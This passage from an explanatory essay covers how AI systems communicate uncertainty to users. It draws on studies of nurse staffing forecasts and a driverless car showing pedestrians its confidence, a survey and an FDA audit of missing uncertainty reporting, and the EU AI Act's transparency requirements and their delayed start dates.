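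Even people who understood the band wondered what to do with it. One participant said it was of little use to an experienced planner, but also suggested scheduling spare staff on days when the forecast of absences was uncertain. A ward might have seven nurses on a shift that is forecast to need six. If the band runs from five to seven, the chance of needing more than seven is about 2.5%. If it runs from three to nine, the chance is about 26%, assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve. If a shortage would cost nine times as much as the standby nurse who prevents it, arranging a standby is worthwhile when the chance of a shortage is above 11%, so only the wider band justifies one. A message giving the chance of a shortage would be easier to use than the band.

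### Pedestrians and a doubtful car

Some people welcome a machine's display of uncertainty as honest, while others see it as a fault. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people crossed a virtual reality street at night in front of a driverless car. The car always stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In some trials, a screen on the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, how unevenly the car braked indicated its confidence level.

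In interviews afterwards, 12 people said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one of them said this suggested honesty. Eight said they would trust it less, including two who doubted that a driverless car should make mistakes at all. Three thought the uneven braking was a system error, and four thought the percentage was the battery level. Fifteen thought communicating uncertainty was beneficial, while eight thought it was unnecessary, including one who only wanted to know whether it was safe to cross.

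That objection is reasonable, because the number doesn't directly tell pedestrians whether it is safe to cross. Next to "Pedestrian Detected", 20% could mean that the system has low confidence that anyone is there. Stopping the car despite that doubt is cautious, but a pedestrian may reasonably take the low number as a sign of danger. One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another felt insecure even at 95%.

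Participants rated trust and safety higher when the car used the screen than when it used uneven braking. But every trial included one or the other, so the experiment can't show whether displaying confidence is better than displaying nothing.

### When lower confidence is the intended effect

A fall in users' confidence is useful if they were overconfident and harmful otherwise. The nurse study can't show which was the case, because Rollwagen and colleagues constructed the bands by hand to suit the tasks and tested how well people read the forecasts, not how well they staffed a ward. The fall could reflect sensible doubt about the forecasts or confusion about the display, and the frequent misreadings suggest that confusion played a part.

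An uncertainty display that makes people doubt only the wrong answers is more useful than one that makes them equally doubtful about every answer. Both could lower average confidence by the same amount, so a questionnaire that measures only overall confidence can't distinguish between them.

The earlier experiment on identifying plants and animals better illustrates the intended effect, because the percentages made people less overconfident. Justified doubt can still be a burden when people cannot act on it. A ward manager can arrange a standby nurse, but someone with no other source of advice may only become more worried.

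### How often systems show uncertainty

Many systems don't show users an uncertainty estimate. For the 2021 paper with the sine curve, Valdenegro-Toro surveyed computer vision applications, chosen for the popularity of their methods, their importance to society and their involvement with people. He excluded work tested mainly in simulation. Of the 16 entries in the survey's table, which include detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tracking pedestrians, 15 have "None" under uncertainty.

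The exception was a system for detecting breast cancer that used an ensemble of three networks. Its developers used the ensemble to improve accuracy but did not show users how much the networks disagreed, which could have helped doctors identify doubtful scans. Some of the other systems produced probabilities but did not calibrate them.

Valdenegro-Toro demands that all computer vision applications use only methods that produce calibrated epistemic uncertainty, mainly so that they can detect unfamiliar inputs. Several popular methods already had versions that estimate epistemic uncertainty. However, a reliability diagram can't check epistemic uncertainty separately, because accuracy also depends on noise in the data. Valdenegro-Toro also acknowledges that good epistemic methods can fail under distribution shift. Banning all other methods would exclude useful simpler safeguards, such as the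 photograph quality check in Google's retinal system. The case for telling users about uncertainty is stronger than the case for requiring one way of estimating it.

The survey is also a small, hand-picked sample of research papers, so 15 out of 16 isn't an estimate of how many products lack uncertainty estimates. A much larger audit, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), examined the public documentation for 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documentation omitted the study design for 323 devices and the demographics of the people in the data for 660. A doctor whose device shows 90% confidence may therefore be unable to find out whether its developers tested it on patients like the one being treated. The audit doesn't show how many devices display a confidence score. The number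 of cleared AI devices has since reached 1,357, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

There seems to be no comparable audit of chatbots or consumer apps. The closest evidence is the check of release documents for nine families of language models, which found no calibration results, and the report that mushroom apps compute a ranked list but display only one name.

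### Why developers leave it out

Valdenegro-Toro believes the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation for each answer as a single network. Another obstacle is that practical methods only approximate the ideal calculation, so their estimates can be poor.

Neither reason explains why developers would hide probabilities their app has already computed. iNaturalist's staff at first withheld the app's probabilities because they feared users would read too much into them. Developers may also worry about putting users off, since people in some earlier experiments preferred advice that sounded confident. These motives are plausible, but a survey of developers would be needed to show how much each matters.

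*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* reports that developers in radiology also have few guidelines or best practices for telling doctors when a model is less confident in a particular prediction. Hospitals usually monitor these systems by comparing past results with labels that radiologists add by hand, which is too late to help a doctor reading the current scan.

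### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including hiring systems and many of those in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what providers must tell deployers, the organisations or professionals that use a system. Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people.

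According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

None of the three articles explicitly requires a confidence score for each output, though a regulator might decide that some systems need one to make their output interpretable. The accuracy figure in the instructions is an average, and in the experiments described earlier, telling people a system's average accuracy did little to improve their decisions. The information about groups and circumstances could be more useful. For example, a hospital that knew the mould identifier did worse on images from other hospitals would have reason to distrust its "credible" label.

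These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

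Under the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, most high-risk systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can limit these requirements for regulated products if other EU laws offer at least equivalent protection. Mushroom apps and general-purpose chatbots will probably not count as high-risk in ordinary use, so these three articles would not require developers to tell users how accurate those systems are.
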